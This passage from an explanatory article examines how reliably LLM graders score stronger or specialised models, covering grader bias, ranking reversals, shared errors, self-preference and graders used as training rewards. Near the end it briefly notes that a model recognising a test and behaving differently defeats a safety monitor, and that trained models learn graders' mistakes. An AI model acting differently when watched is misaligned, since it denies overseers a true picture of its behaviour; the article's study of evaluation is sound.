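Some of these false references were absurd, such as the name of a man who had never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. Overruling a reference like that is arguably sensible. With plausible false references, GPT-4o dropped less, from 99.1 to 77.1 percent. For a professional model, the worry is that the grader will take a true reference for a mistake, perhaps because a tax rate changed after the grader's training. Newer graders seem much less prone to this. On the same science questions, GPT-5, released in 2025, dropped only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent with the absurd references. Long reasoning may partly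 explain the improvement. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons at length before answering kept 85.2 percent, while the ordinary version kept 49.3 percent.

### Knowing the answer and using it

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict *No Free Labels*. Lin, Wei and colleagues tested 11 graders on 21 tasks and found that the ability to answer a question is only weakly related to the ability to grade it. They argue that a strong model is not necessarily a reliable grader.

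Three weaker models (Ministral 8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) wrote the answers, and each grader marked every answer as correct or incorrect. Lin and colleagues then recorded three yes-or-no facts for each answer: whether the grader could answer the question itself (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the answer under test was right (A). A plain correlation between G and J would be misleading, because graders tend to say "correct". They look good on easy questions, where most answers are correct anyway. The team therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of A:

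r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²))

They calculated this for each of the 11 graders on three sets of questions. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that grading ability is "largely independent" of answering ability.

That conclusion seems too strong, because their own breakdown of the verdicts looks quite different. The table shows how four of the graders did on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

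| Grader | Knew: right answers passed | Knew: wrong answers failed | Missed: right answers passed | Missed: wrong answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 60% | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 57% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 46% | 73% | 41% |

Llama 3.1 405B passed 74 percent of the right answers and 69 percent of the wrong ones on questions it had missed, so its verdict barely depended on whether the answer was right. Youden's J, the difference between those two pass rates, was 0.05 on these questions and 0.56 on questions it knew. Across all 11 graders, J ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 on missed questions and from 0.36 to 0.70 on known ones.

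The partial correlation for Llama on this set was 0.28, which Lin and colleagues class as weak. But in the same verdicts, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 60 to 31 percent. Correlations between yes-or-no facts are often small even when the practical difference is large, partly because a grader with only two possible verdicts is often right by luck.

The table also shows that a grader can know the right answer and still pass a wrong one. Llama passed 40 percent of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly itself. It may have followed the argument it was reading instead of working out its own.

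Lin and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each grader its own answer as the reference, with instructions to solve the question before judging. The partial correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases, and for Llama on MMLU-Pro it doubled to 0.57. A higher correlation means only that the verdicts follow the grader's own answers more closely, which helps if those answers are mostly right. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved grading only for models that got more than about half the questions right. The team warns that this threshold will vary between question sets.

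*No Free Labels* is consistent with this. When GPT-4o graded using its own answers, its kappa rose on questions it had answered correctly and fell on those it had missed. The two studies disagree mainly about how to describe the result. Graders seem to do little better than guess on questions they can't answer, and even on questions they can answer, they do well only if they use what they know.

The apparent link between answering ability and grading ability also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, on both answering about 4,400 questions with known answers and grading responses to them. On easy questions, better answerers were not noticeably better graders, because nearly every model graded well. On questions of medium difficulty, grading improved steadily with answering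 ability. On the hardest questions, it improved only once answering ability passed a certain point. A study that mixes easy and hard questions will therefore find a weaker link than one that concentrates on questions of medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors to see if they are right. Similarly, a grader can check some professional work without knowing the right answer, for example by looking up whether a cited case exists or adding up a balance sheet to see if it balances. But a grader can check the $7,875 in the lease question only by knowing the rule and redoing the sum.

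### Graders from 2026

GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Krumdick and colleagues revised their study, and current models would probably answer many more of its questions. The closest thing to a replication with newer graders is Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). The researchers took good answers to hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and planted a single error in each, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition in code. They then asked models to repair the answers, with and without feedback that explained the error.

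The grading test used pairs of repairs by a small model, Qwen3-8B, in which one repair fixed the error and the other did not. Gemini-3-Flash chose the successful repair 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2 percent of the time when it needed feedback.

The grader was still right more than half the time on errors it couldn't fix alone, so this is a much milder failure than GPT-4o's, but the tasks differ too much to say how much of that is progress. A grader can know the subject and still miss a planted error in a long answer, and seeing a successful repair next to a failed one may reveal the error. The researchers also relied on another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to decide which repairs had worked, though its decisions agreed well with human checks on a sample (kappa 0.81).

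In the same study, using a stronger grader helped with Qwen3-8B's errors but made almost no difference with Gemini-3-Flash's. On errors that Qwen3-8B could fix only with feedback, Qwen3-8B chose the successful repair 67.6 percent of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Pro 80.8 percent. On errors that Gemini-3-Flash could fix only with feedback, the rates were 54.4 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and 54.6 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that errors too hard for Qwen were still easy for the larger Gemini model, while errors too hard for one Gemini model tended to be hard for the other as well.

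*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar benefit from a stronger grader. Small models answered each math or science question four times, and a grader chose among the answers when they disagreed. Compared with taking the most common answer, a stronger outside grader raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points on three benchmarks. When the small models graded their own answers with the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points.

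Half of the questions in that study were altered versions of existing ones. The outside grader had answered every altered question correctly when the team built the set, so it was certain to know those answers. It also improved accuracy by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original questions, which had no such filter. But the team used only one outside grader, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from its size, its training or simply its being a different model.

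When a question has no single correct answer for a grader to know, the grader's general ability may be the best available guide to how well it will grade. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several graders scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts', slightly higher than the 0.57 between the experts themselves. Weaker graders had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another only on soundness, the quality closest to correctness.

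Newer graders will get fewer questions wrong themselves, so fewer of their verdicts will be at risk. But the evidence from 2026 still suggests that they grade worse on the questions they get wrong, and a specialised field probably has more of these than a general test.

### When the model under test is the specialist

A team builds a specialised model in the hope that it will know things a general model doesn't. If the team succeeds, its model will correctly answer some questions that the grader would get wrong. Without a reference answer, the grader may well mark those answers wrong, and the team will see no benefit from the extra training.

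The grader may also pass errors that it would have made itself, which is more likely when the two models are related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that one accepted the other's errors more often when their answers were more alike. A firm that built its accounting model from Llama should be wary of using another Llama as the grader, even a much larger one.

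But training on a profession doesn't guarantee that a model knows more about it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a model tuned for medicine, with its general counterpart of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialised terms. The study covers only one small family of models, so it doesn't show how common this is. Still, the result is a good reason to test a specialist model before assuming that no general model can grade it.

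*ECG-LLM* (2025) tested models on 417 questions about electrocardiography, the reading of heart traces. Claude, a general model, scored higher than Llama models tuned for the field. An expert checked a sample of the grader's verdicts on the tuned models and agreed with 80 percent. The expert confirmed every answer the grader had passed but also accepted nearly half of those it had failed, so the tuned models were better than their scores suggested. The expert did not check Claude's answers. Its score may also have been too low, so correcting the scores might or might not change the ranking.

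These errors were the opposite of those in Lin and colleagues' study, where the graders passed too many wrong answers. In its review of earlier work, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also reports that graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A firm therefore has to measure whether its own grader is too lenient or too strict.

### Having the grader sit the exam first

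The firm can use Krumdick and colleagues' method to find which questions its grader gets wrong. The grader first answers a sample of test questions that have checked reference answers, without seeing the references or the small model's answers, and an expert marks its work. The grader then marks the small model's answers to the same questions, again without references, and the firm compares the grader's verdicts with the expert's. The firm reports the rate of agreement separately for the questions the grader answered correctly and the ones it got wrong.

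General benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model grades. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' scores on standard benchmarks with how well they graded the safety of other models' answers, and found no consistent relationship.

Suppose the firm tries this with 100 questions and gets the following (invented) results.

| | Questions the grader knew | Questions it missed | All questions |
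|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers passed | 57 of 60 | 5 of 8 | 62 of 68 |
| Wrong answers failed | 16 of 20 | 4 of 12 | 20 of 32 |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 45% | 82% |

The grader's agreement rate was 82 percent overall but slightly below 50 percent on the one-fifth of questions that it couldn't answer itself. Those questions accounted for 8 of the 12 wrong answers that it passed.

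The firm could add references for the 20 questions the grader missed and run the grading again. If the agreement rate on those questions rises to about 90 percent, the grader only lacked the right answers. If it doesn't, the grader may be ignoring the references, or the questions may be ambiguous. References might also help with the 4 wrong answers that the grader passed on questions it could answer, but the firm could first try telling it to solve each of those questions before it reads the answer.

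When the grader marks answers to the exam questions, the firm should give it the references it already has for them. The exam is useful for all the other questions, where nobody has written a reference yet. If the grader gets 95 percent of the lease questions right but only 55 percent of those on deferred tax, the firm knows to have its experts write references for deferred tax.

The grader should take the exam with the same model version, settings and tools that it will use for grading. It should answer each question several times, because a model can get a question right once by luck. The firm could count a question as known if at least four of five attempts get the answer and the main steps right. The grader must not mark its own exam, since it would probably pass its own mistakes. An expert with a reference can mark it quickly when the answer is a figure like $7,875.

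Without a reference answer, running the grader several times can still reveal some of its errors. If it produces $10,500, $7,875 and $3,000 on three tries, it can't reliably determine how to treat the lease. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

The main weakness of the method is that a good grader misses few questions, so there are few cases to study. In the example, the grader caught 4 of the 12 wrong answers to questions it had missed, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. A grader that missed 5 percent of 100 questions would leave only five to study. The firm can get around this by choosing more questions from topics it expects to be hard, as long as it doesn't treat the overall agreement rate on that sample as typical. It will also have to repeat the exam whenever it changes grader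 versions, but it can reuse the questions and references.

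## What goes wrong when the model is better than its grader

A firm that grades a thousand answers usually reports only the share that passed. The grader's mistakes could cancel out in that total, because each wrong answer that passes offsets a right answer that fails. They only partly cancelled in the firm's invented exam, where the grader passed 12 wrong answers and failed 6 right ones, giving a score of 74 to a model that got 68 of 100 answers right.

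The extra six points are the grader bias, which is the average score the grader gives a model minus the score experts would give it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate it from the model's accuracy b, the grader's true positive rate p and its true negative rate q:

grader bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are right but fail. In the exam, b was 0.68, p was 62/68 and q was 20/32, so the bias was 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06.

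Now suppose the firm retrains its model until 95 of 100 answers are right, and the grader's two rates stay the same. The grader will pass about 2 of the 5 wrong answers and fail about 8 of the 95 right ones. The model scores 88.5, which is 6.5 points too low, because a better model gives the grader fewer wrong answers to pass and more right answers to fail. With these rates, the grader scores models below about 81 percent accuracy too high and models above that too low.

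Adding b to the bias gives the score itself:

grader's score = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

The factor p + q − 1 is Youden's J, here 0.54, so a real improvement of 27 points shows up as 14.5. That understates the firm's progress, but the better model still gets the higher score. If J is positive and the two rates are the same for every model, the grader will rank the models correctly, given enough questions. The ranking can be wrong when the rates differ between models.

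### How a grader can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can rank models in exactly the wrong order when every model is better than the grader. Suppose a grader marks answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular lease qualifies for an exemption, by comparing them with its own answers, which are right only on questions 1 to 6.

| Model | Right on questions | Accuracy | Matches the grader on | Grader's score | Grader bias |
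|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 80% | 1 to 6, 9 and 10 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 1 to 9 | 90% | 1 to 6 and 10 | 70% | −20 points |
| C | 1 to 10 | 100% | 1 to 6 | 60% | −40 points |

All three models get credit for questions 1 to 6. On the other four, the grader is wrong, so a model gets credit only by making the same mistake. A does this twice, B once and C never, so C scores lowest even though it answers every question correctly.

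In this situation, each model's score is the grader's accuracy plus the model's own error rate, so the score falls as the model makes fewer mistakes. For A, the score is 60 + 20 = 80.

The proof requires three conditions. First, each question must have only two possible answers, so that any two wrong answers to it are the same. Second, every model must be right wherever the grader is right. Third, the grader must mark answers only by comparing them with its own.

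The second condition is more plausible than it sounds. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work on image and text classifiers by Mania and Sra, who observed that a more accurate classifier gets most of the cases right that a less accurate one does, plus others. A firm that trains a specialist from a general model similarly hopes the specialist will keep the general knowledge and add to it.

With more than two possible answers, the effect gets weaker but doesn't go away. A model and a grader can then give different wrong answers to a question, and the model gets no credit for it. If A, B and C never shared a wrong answer with the grader, all three would score 60 percent, so the grader would not reverse the ranking, but it would not distinguish a model with two mistakes from a model with none.

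To show the effect on real questions, Dorner and colleagues used MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge that is older and easier than MMLU-Pro. They created fictitious models by correcting more and more of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers, then scored them against GPT-4's answers instead of the official key. GPT-4 was right on 84 percent of the questions, but scoring against its answers badly distorted the ranking. They also used Llama 3 70B, which was 79 percent accurate, to score the top ten models in a public MMLU ranking from July 2024. This scrambled much of the order but did not fully reverse it.

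Most graders don't meet the third condition. A grader that reads a free-form answer may accept its argument even if the grader would have answered differently. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B passed right answers only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones on questions it had itself answered wrongly. If that gap held for every model, a firm that corrected 20 of its model's answers to such questions would see the score rise by about one answer. With a grader that reads arguments, the score will probably hardly move in most cases and fall only in extreme ones. Either way, the firm could wrongly conclude that its specialist training had failed.

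### Why a high agreement rate does not help

The agreement rate counts the grader's two kinds of mistake together, while the bias subtracts one from the other. An agreement rate of 90 percent means the grader is wrong about 10 answers in 100, but it does not show whether the grader was too lenient or too harsh on them.

Suppose the firm's old model gets 80 of 100 questions right. The grader passes all 80 and also 10 of the wrong answers, so the model scores 90. The new model gets 90 right, but the grader fails 10 of those along with all 10 wrong answers, so it scores 80. The grader's agreement rate is 90 percent for both models, but the worse model scores ten points higher.

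Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with experts at rate r can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 1 − r, provided the model has enough wrong or right answers for all the grader's mistakes to fall on one side. The grader is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85 percent agreement, the figure that made graders popular, the difference must exceed 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and to guarantee their order the grader would have to agree with experts more than 99 percent of the time on each model.

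This worst case requires the grader's mistakes to favour one model over the other as much as possible, and few real comparisons will be that lopsided. But a milder version may be common when the firm compares a general model with its own specialist model, because the specialist is more likely to be right where the grader is wrong.

A low agreement rate can also be harmless. In another test on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that had the right answer only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly. The grader on the ten yes-or-no questions was also right 60 percent of the time, but its mistakes fell on particular questions. If they fell at random instead, models A, B and C would score about 56, 58 and 60 percent over many such questions. This order is right, but the gaps are a fifth of their true size, so the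 firm would need a lot of questions to detect them.

The grader's random mistakes affect all models alike. The dangerous mistakes depend on which model gave the answer. The agreement rate doesn't show which kind the grader is making, so the firm would have to measure p and q separately for each model it wants to compare.

### Shared errors

Model A scored 80 percent only because the grader also made its two mistakes. A model D that also gets eight of the ten questions right, but misses questions 1 and 2 instead of 9 and 10, would match the grader only on questions 3 to 6 and score 40 percent. A and D are equally accurate, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from which questions they get wrong.

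*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real graders favour models that resemble them. Two good models often agree just because both are usually right, so the paper uses a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. The measure uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement calculated as how often the two models, given their accuracies, would give the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated.

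Two models that are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions would, by chance, both be right 64 percent of the time and both pick the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, so they would agree 65.3 percent of the time. If they actually give the same answer 85 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.57. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a near-tie between two options counts differently from a confident choice.

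The team used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Nine graders then marked the free-form answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers.

All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble a good grader and also deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. The control is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice accuracy, while the graders marked free-form answers. The study also can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how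 to make a model less similar to a grader without also changing how good it is.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B, as the grader, ranked the worse model first. It gave 71 percent to Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent to Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B got only 41 percent of the multiple-choice questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51 percent.

If the multiple-choice figures are close to the true accuracy of the free-form answers, the grader was far too lenient with both models. It would have passed at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from the small Qwen model, or about half, even if it passed every right one. For Llama, the same calculation gives at least 16 of every 49, or about a third. The small Qwen model also had more wrong answers to pass, but if the grader had passed the same share of Llama's wrong answers as of Qwen's, Llama would have scored about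 76 percent and come first.

A grader from a different company may still make mistakes similar to those of the model it grades. Goel and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and paired only models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as graders. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, today's best graders resemble each other, and the models they grade, more closely in their mistakes than older graders did.

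### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers, or those of its model family, too high. Several teams had found it before Goel and colleagues studied it, and some public rankings left out the grader in response. Goel and colleagues treat self-preference as the extreme case of a preference for similar models. If they are right, leaving out the grader removes only the most obvious case, because the ranking still includes models from its family and others that resemble it.

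A strong grader may score its own answers highly because they are the best, so a fair test for self-preference compares its biases, the gaps between its scores and the experts', instead of the scores themselves. If experts would give both the grader's answers and another model's answers 80 percent, and the grader gives its own 88 and the other model's 83, its biases are 8 and 3 points, and self-preference accounts for the 5-point difference. The two models should be about equally accurate, because the bias formula gives different results for good and bad models even when the grader treats them the same.

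Mahbub and Feng's experiment suggests that self-preference comes at least as much from a grader agreeing with its own answers as from recognising its own style. Hiding the model's name or rewording its answers is therefore unlikely to eliminate it.

Many teams build a specialist model by fine-tuning an open model on answers that a larger model wrote. If that larger model then grades the specialist, it is grading a model trained to imitate its answers, including the mistakes. This connection can be hard to see, so when choosing a grader, the firm should check which model wrote the specialist's training data as well as which model the specialist was fine-tuned from.

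### How fine-tuned graders age

Some teams fine-tune a small model as a grader because it can match a large general model at lower cost. They train it on answers from the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such graders judge answers from newer models.

They sorted nine open models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of Olympiad-style math problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. They paired right and wrong answers from the same model to the same question, and the grader had to pick the right one. They trained each of three graders, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods, which gave nine combinations. The table shows the range of results on the math problems.

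| Comparison | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Grader trained on old answers: grading new answers instead of old ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Grading new answers: grader trained on new answers instead of old ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Grading old answers: grader trained on new answers instead of old ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Any grader: questions absent from its training instead of questions in it | −10.2 to +0.6 |

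All nine graders trained on old answers did worse on new ones. Graders trained on new answers did better on new answers than on old ones in eight of nine cases, so the drop seems to be due more to unfamiliar answers than to stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot.

Retraining on new answers helped in every case and reduced accuracy on old ones only slightly. Graders trained only on good verdicts gained at most 2 points, while those also trained on bad verdicts, as examples to avoid, gained at least 4. Continuing to train the old grader on new answers also worked, and gave more even accuracy across old and new answers than training only on new ones.

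A loss of 1 to 6 points is modest, but it falls on the answers of the better models. If a firm trained its grader on answers from last year's model and now uses it to compare that model with a stronger one, the grader's error rates probably differ between the two, which can make the ranking wrong. The larger losses on unfamiliar questions are a separate problem. A firm that tests its grader on questions from the grader's training data will overestimate how well the grader handles new ones.

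### Where a weaker grader still works

A weaker grader can do well on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose the firm's model has to find the clause in a 200-page contract that lets a tenant leave early. If it cites clause 41.3, the grader only has to read clause 41.3. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit, under which a weaker grader can save at most half of the expert labels, does not apply to tasks like this. But even in this task, the advantage disappears if the model answers that no such clause exists, because the grader then has to read all 200 pages.

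*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) aims to detect whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour, for example by making it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Kaplan argues that the grader need not be stronger than the model, because its blind spots and biases cancel out when the two versions are compared, provided they are the same for both. Kaplan notes that the grader still can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and that no grader can help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

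As a check, Kaplan compared two samples from the same unchanged model and found no difference, as expected. This rules out false alarms, but it can't show that the grader's mistakes stay the same when the model changes. Even if p and q stay fixed, the biases don't fully cancel, because they also depend on b. In that case, comparing the two models' scores gives the right direction for the difference but shrinks its size by the factor J. In Kaplan's tests, one grader recognised only 77 percent of answers known to contain harmful medical advice, so it underestimated how much harmful advice the models gave.

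The argument is fairly convincing for the tendencies Kaplan was measuring, such as self-interest and acceptance of oversight. A grader can detect whether a model refused a request without any medical knowledge. The argument is much weaker for correctness. Models A and B could easily be two versions of one model, with B trained to fix question 9. The grader can't answer question 9 correctly, so its scores show a ten-point decline where there was a ten-point gain. The accounting firm can reasonably use a fixed grader to check whether the new version has become more evasive or more verbose, but can't safely rely on it to check whether that version has learned deferred tax.

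Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the models' randomness, and only 2 to 16 percent came from the grader. A firm that wants to detect smaller changes of this kind should therefore test with more questions before it pays for a better grader.

### Predicting the ability of newer models

Weaker models may also be able to estimate a stronger model's ability without marking its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions in science, math, coding and cybersecurity that had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Each transcript contained everything a model wrote while working on a question, including its reasoning and tool use. The researchers kept only transcripts that ended in the right answer, so the grader could not judge a model by whether it had succeeded.

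For each half-year, the researchers took eight new models and used seven or eight from the previous half-year as references. The grader was one of the three best reference models. It read two correct transcripts for the same question, in both orders, and said which one came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities the researchers already knew, showed how often the grader preferred the better one:

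log-odds of winning = k × difference in ability

Here k is the grader's sensitivity, which the researchers estimated separately for each benchmark. If k is 1 and a new model wins 73 percent of its comparisons with a reference model, the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the new model is about one unit more able than the reference model. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the new model's ability, which the researchers checked against its results on harder questions that the grader never saw.

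For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, a 5.3-fold reduction from the 1.37 of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. The typical error fell from about 1.2 to about 0.5, on a scale where a small open model and one of the strongest models were 1.7 apart in science. This baseline is easy to beat when every generation improves on the last. When each field was considered separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Still, the estimates did not get worse as the new models moved further ahead of the reference models, although that would be the main worry with a weaker grader.

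The graders' estimates got much worse when the new models worked differently. In early 2025, the study's new models first included some trained to reason at length before answering, while none of the graders had such training yet. In math, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models without this training and 6.20 for five with it. The graders underestimated all five, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. When the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the error was 3.37, but the difference could be due to chance. A firm can't know in advance whether the next model will be a better version of the last one or a new kind, so it would still need some hard questions with known answers to check the estimates.

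The firm also can't use the method to tell whether a given answer is right. In one of the study's examples, two models correctly solved a physics problem whose solutions are +1 and −1 times a constant. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, included a longer derivation, which wrongly stated that the squares of +1 and −1 add up to 1 instead of 2. The grader preferred this answer in both presentation orders and praised its rigour. It missed the error in both comparisons and when scoring the answer alone. The grader's preference for long derivations happened to favour the more capable model here, but the same preference in an accounting grader would help a fluent memo with a wrong figure pass.

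### What a model learns from its grader

Many teams also use the grader's scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can then learn the grader's mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study which of these mistakes the model learns.

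Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know", so the model did best by answering only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. The graders included an answer key, five open models similar in size to the trained ones, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yue and Vance then tested the trained models on new questions.

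The grader's mistakes about single answers mostly affected only the training questions. When a lenient grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but made no more mistakes on other questions. Unfortunately, the grader's knowledge barely carried over to new questions either. Training with the answer key or with Sonnet corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training with no outside knowledge did. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives, and there is no grader to pick out the right answer on a new question.

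When a grader rejected most correct answers to a whole kind of question, the model did learn to stop answering that kind. Models trained with lenient graders never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made the graders stricter. At the strictest setting, a grader based on Qwen3.5 9B accepted an answer only if it gave it a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. This grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to training questions about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama was tested on 187 former capitals that it could name before training and that were not in its training questions. It answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of them, but still named the capitals of present-day states.

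Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94 percent of them right.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. With a grader that rejected answers at random until Llama refused equally often overall, Llama stopped answering half of the questions about former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, out of 750 training questions, Yue and Vance took a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did and changed only those verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5 percent of new questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90 percent when it rejected them all.

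A panel of graders did not help. The graders came from different companies but rated the same answers as doubtful, as Goel and colleagues' work on shared errors would suggest. With a majority vote of five graders, set to be equally strict, the two trained models still lost 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they had known.

The usual measures, overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" answers, also didn't reveal the problem. Both were about the same as after equally strict random grading, because the trained models refused more often on some kinds of question and less often on others. The firm is even less likely to notice the problem if it evaluates the model with the same grader that trained it, since that grader would have failed the missing answers anyway.

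Yue and Vance found a way to teach a model when to say "I don't know" without using a grader. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model itself. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned points. On new questions, this did about as well on average as the real answer key, and the two models lost only 9 and 11 percent of the former capitals. It worked less well where a model was often confidently wrong, so a team still needs some expert labels to decide how many samples must agree.

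These experiments used short factual questions and small models, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same thing happens with long answers. A professional model could plausibly develop a similar gap. For example, if a grader tends to reject correct answers that rely on the low-value exemption, the firm's model might learn to avoid the exemption even where it applies. To look for such gaps before training, the firm can have the grader grade answers that experts have confirmed as correct, and count the rejections by topic. Yue and Vance advise counting the trained model's refusals by topic too, because the total will barely change if the model stops answering questions on one topic.

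## Turning open questions into multiple choice

A firm can keep a grading model's mistakes out of its scores by using multiple-choice questions. The model under test picks one of several options, and a script compares its letter with an answer key, so fluent writing can't raise the score. But someone still has to write the options and the key, and picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it.

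### Converting the lease question

The firm should start with questions that have only one defensible answer, and the lease question doesn't quite qualify. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* lets a business choose, lease by lease, whether to use the low-value exemption. A business that doesn't use it must record an asset and a liability, and to calculate them it needs an interest rate that the question doesn't give. Even with the exemption, the business must drop the even spread if another systematic basis better matches how it benefits from the telephones. An expert would therefore add two facts and ask for one figure:

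*A business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. It uses the low-value exemption and spreads the payments evenly over the term. How much must it accrue at 31 December 2023?*

The expert then writes the key and builds each wrong option from a mistake that a model might really make.

| Option | How a model arrives at it |
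|---|---|
| $4,875 | Correct: $10,500 × 9/12 − $3,000 |
| $7,875 | Forgets to subtract the payment already made |
| $7,500 | Forgets that only nine months fall in 2023 |
| $3,000 | Gives the first payment instead of the accrual |

The small model that charged the full $10,500 to 2023 would pick $7,500, so the firm would learn what went wrong. Wrong answers from earlier versions of the model are a good source of wrong options like this.

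A second expert should answer the question without seeing the key, then confirm that every other option is wrong. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a 19-rule checklist from education research that would help here. For example, the wrong options must be plausible, the grammar of the question must fit every option, and vague words such as "mostly" are not allowed. Another rule is to list numbers in order of size, which helps students, but the firm should shuffle the options for a language model because their order can affect its answer.

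The script counts an answer as correct only if its letter matches the key exactly. The firm should decide in advance how to treat outputs with no readable letter. The simplest rule is to count them as wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

A firm short of expert time may ask a stronger model to write the questions. The stronger model then no longer grades answers, but its mistakes can end up in the answer key. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company financing documents, uses a human-written key for this reason. A model-written key can contain the same mistakes that the tested model makes, so agreement between them can look like accuracy. If both models leave out the nine months, the key will be $7,500, and the small model will gain a point for its error while a better version that picks $4,875 will lose one.

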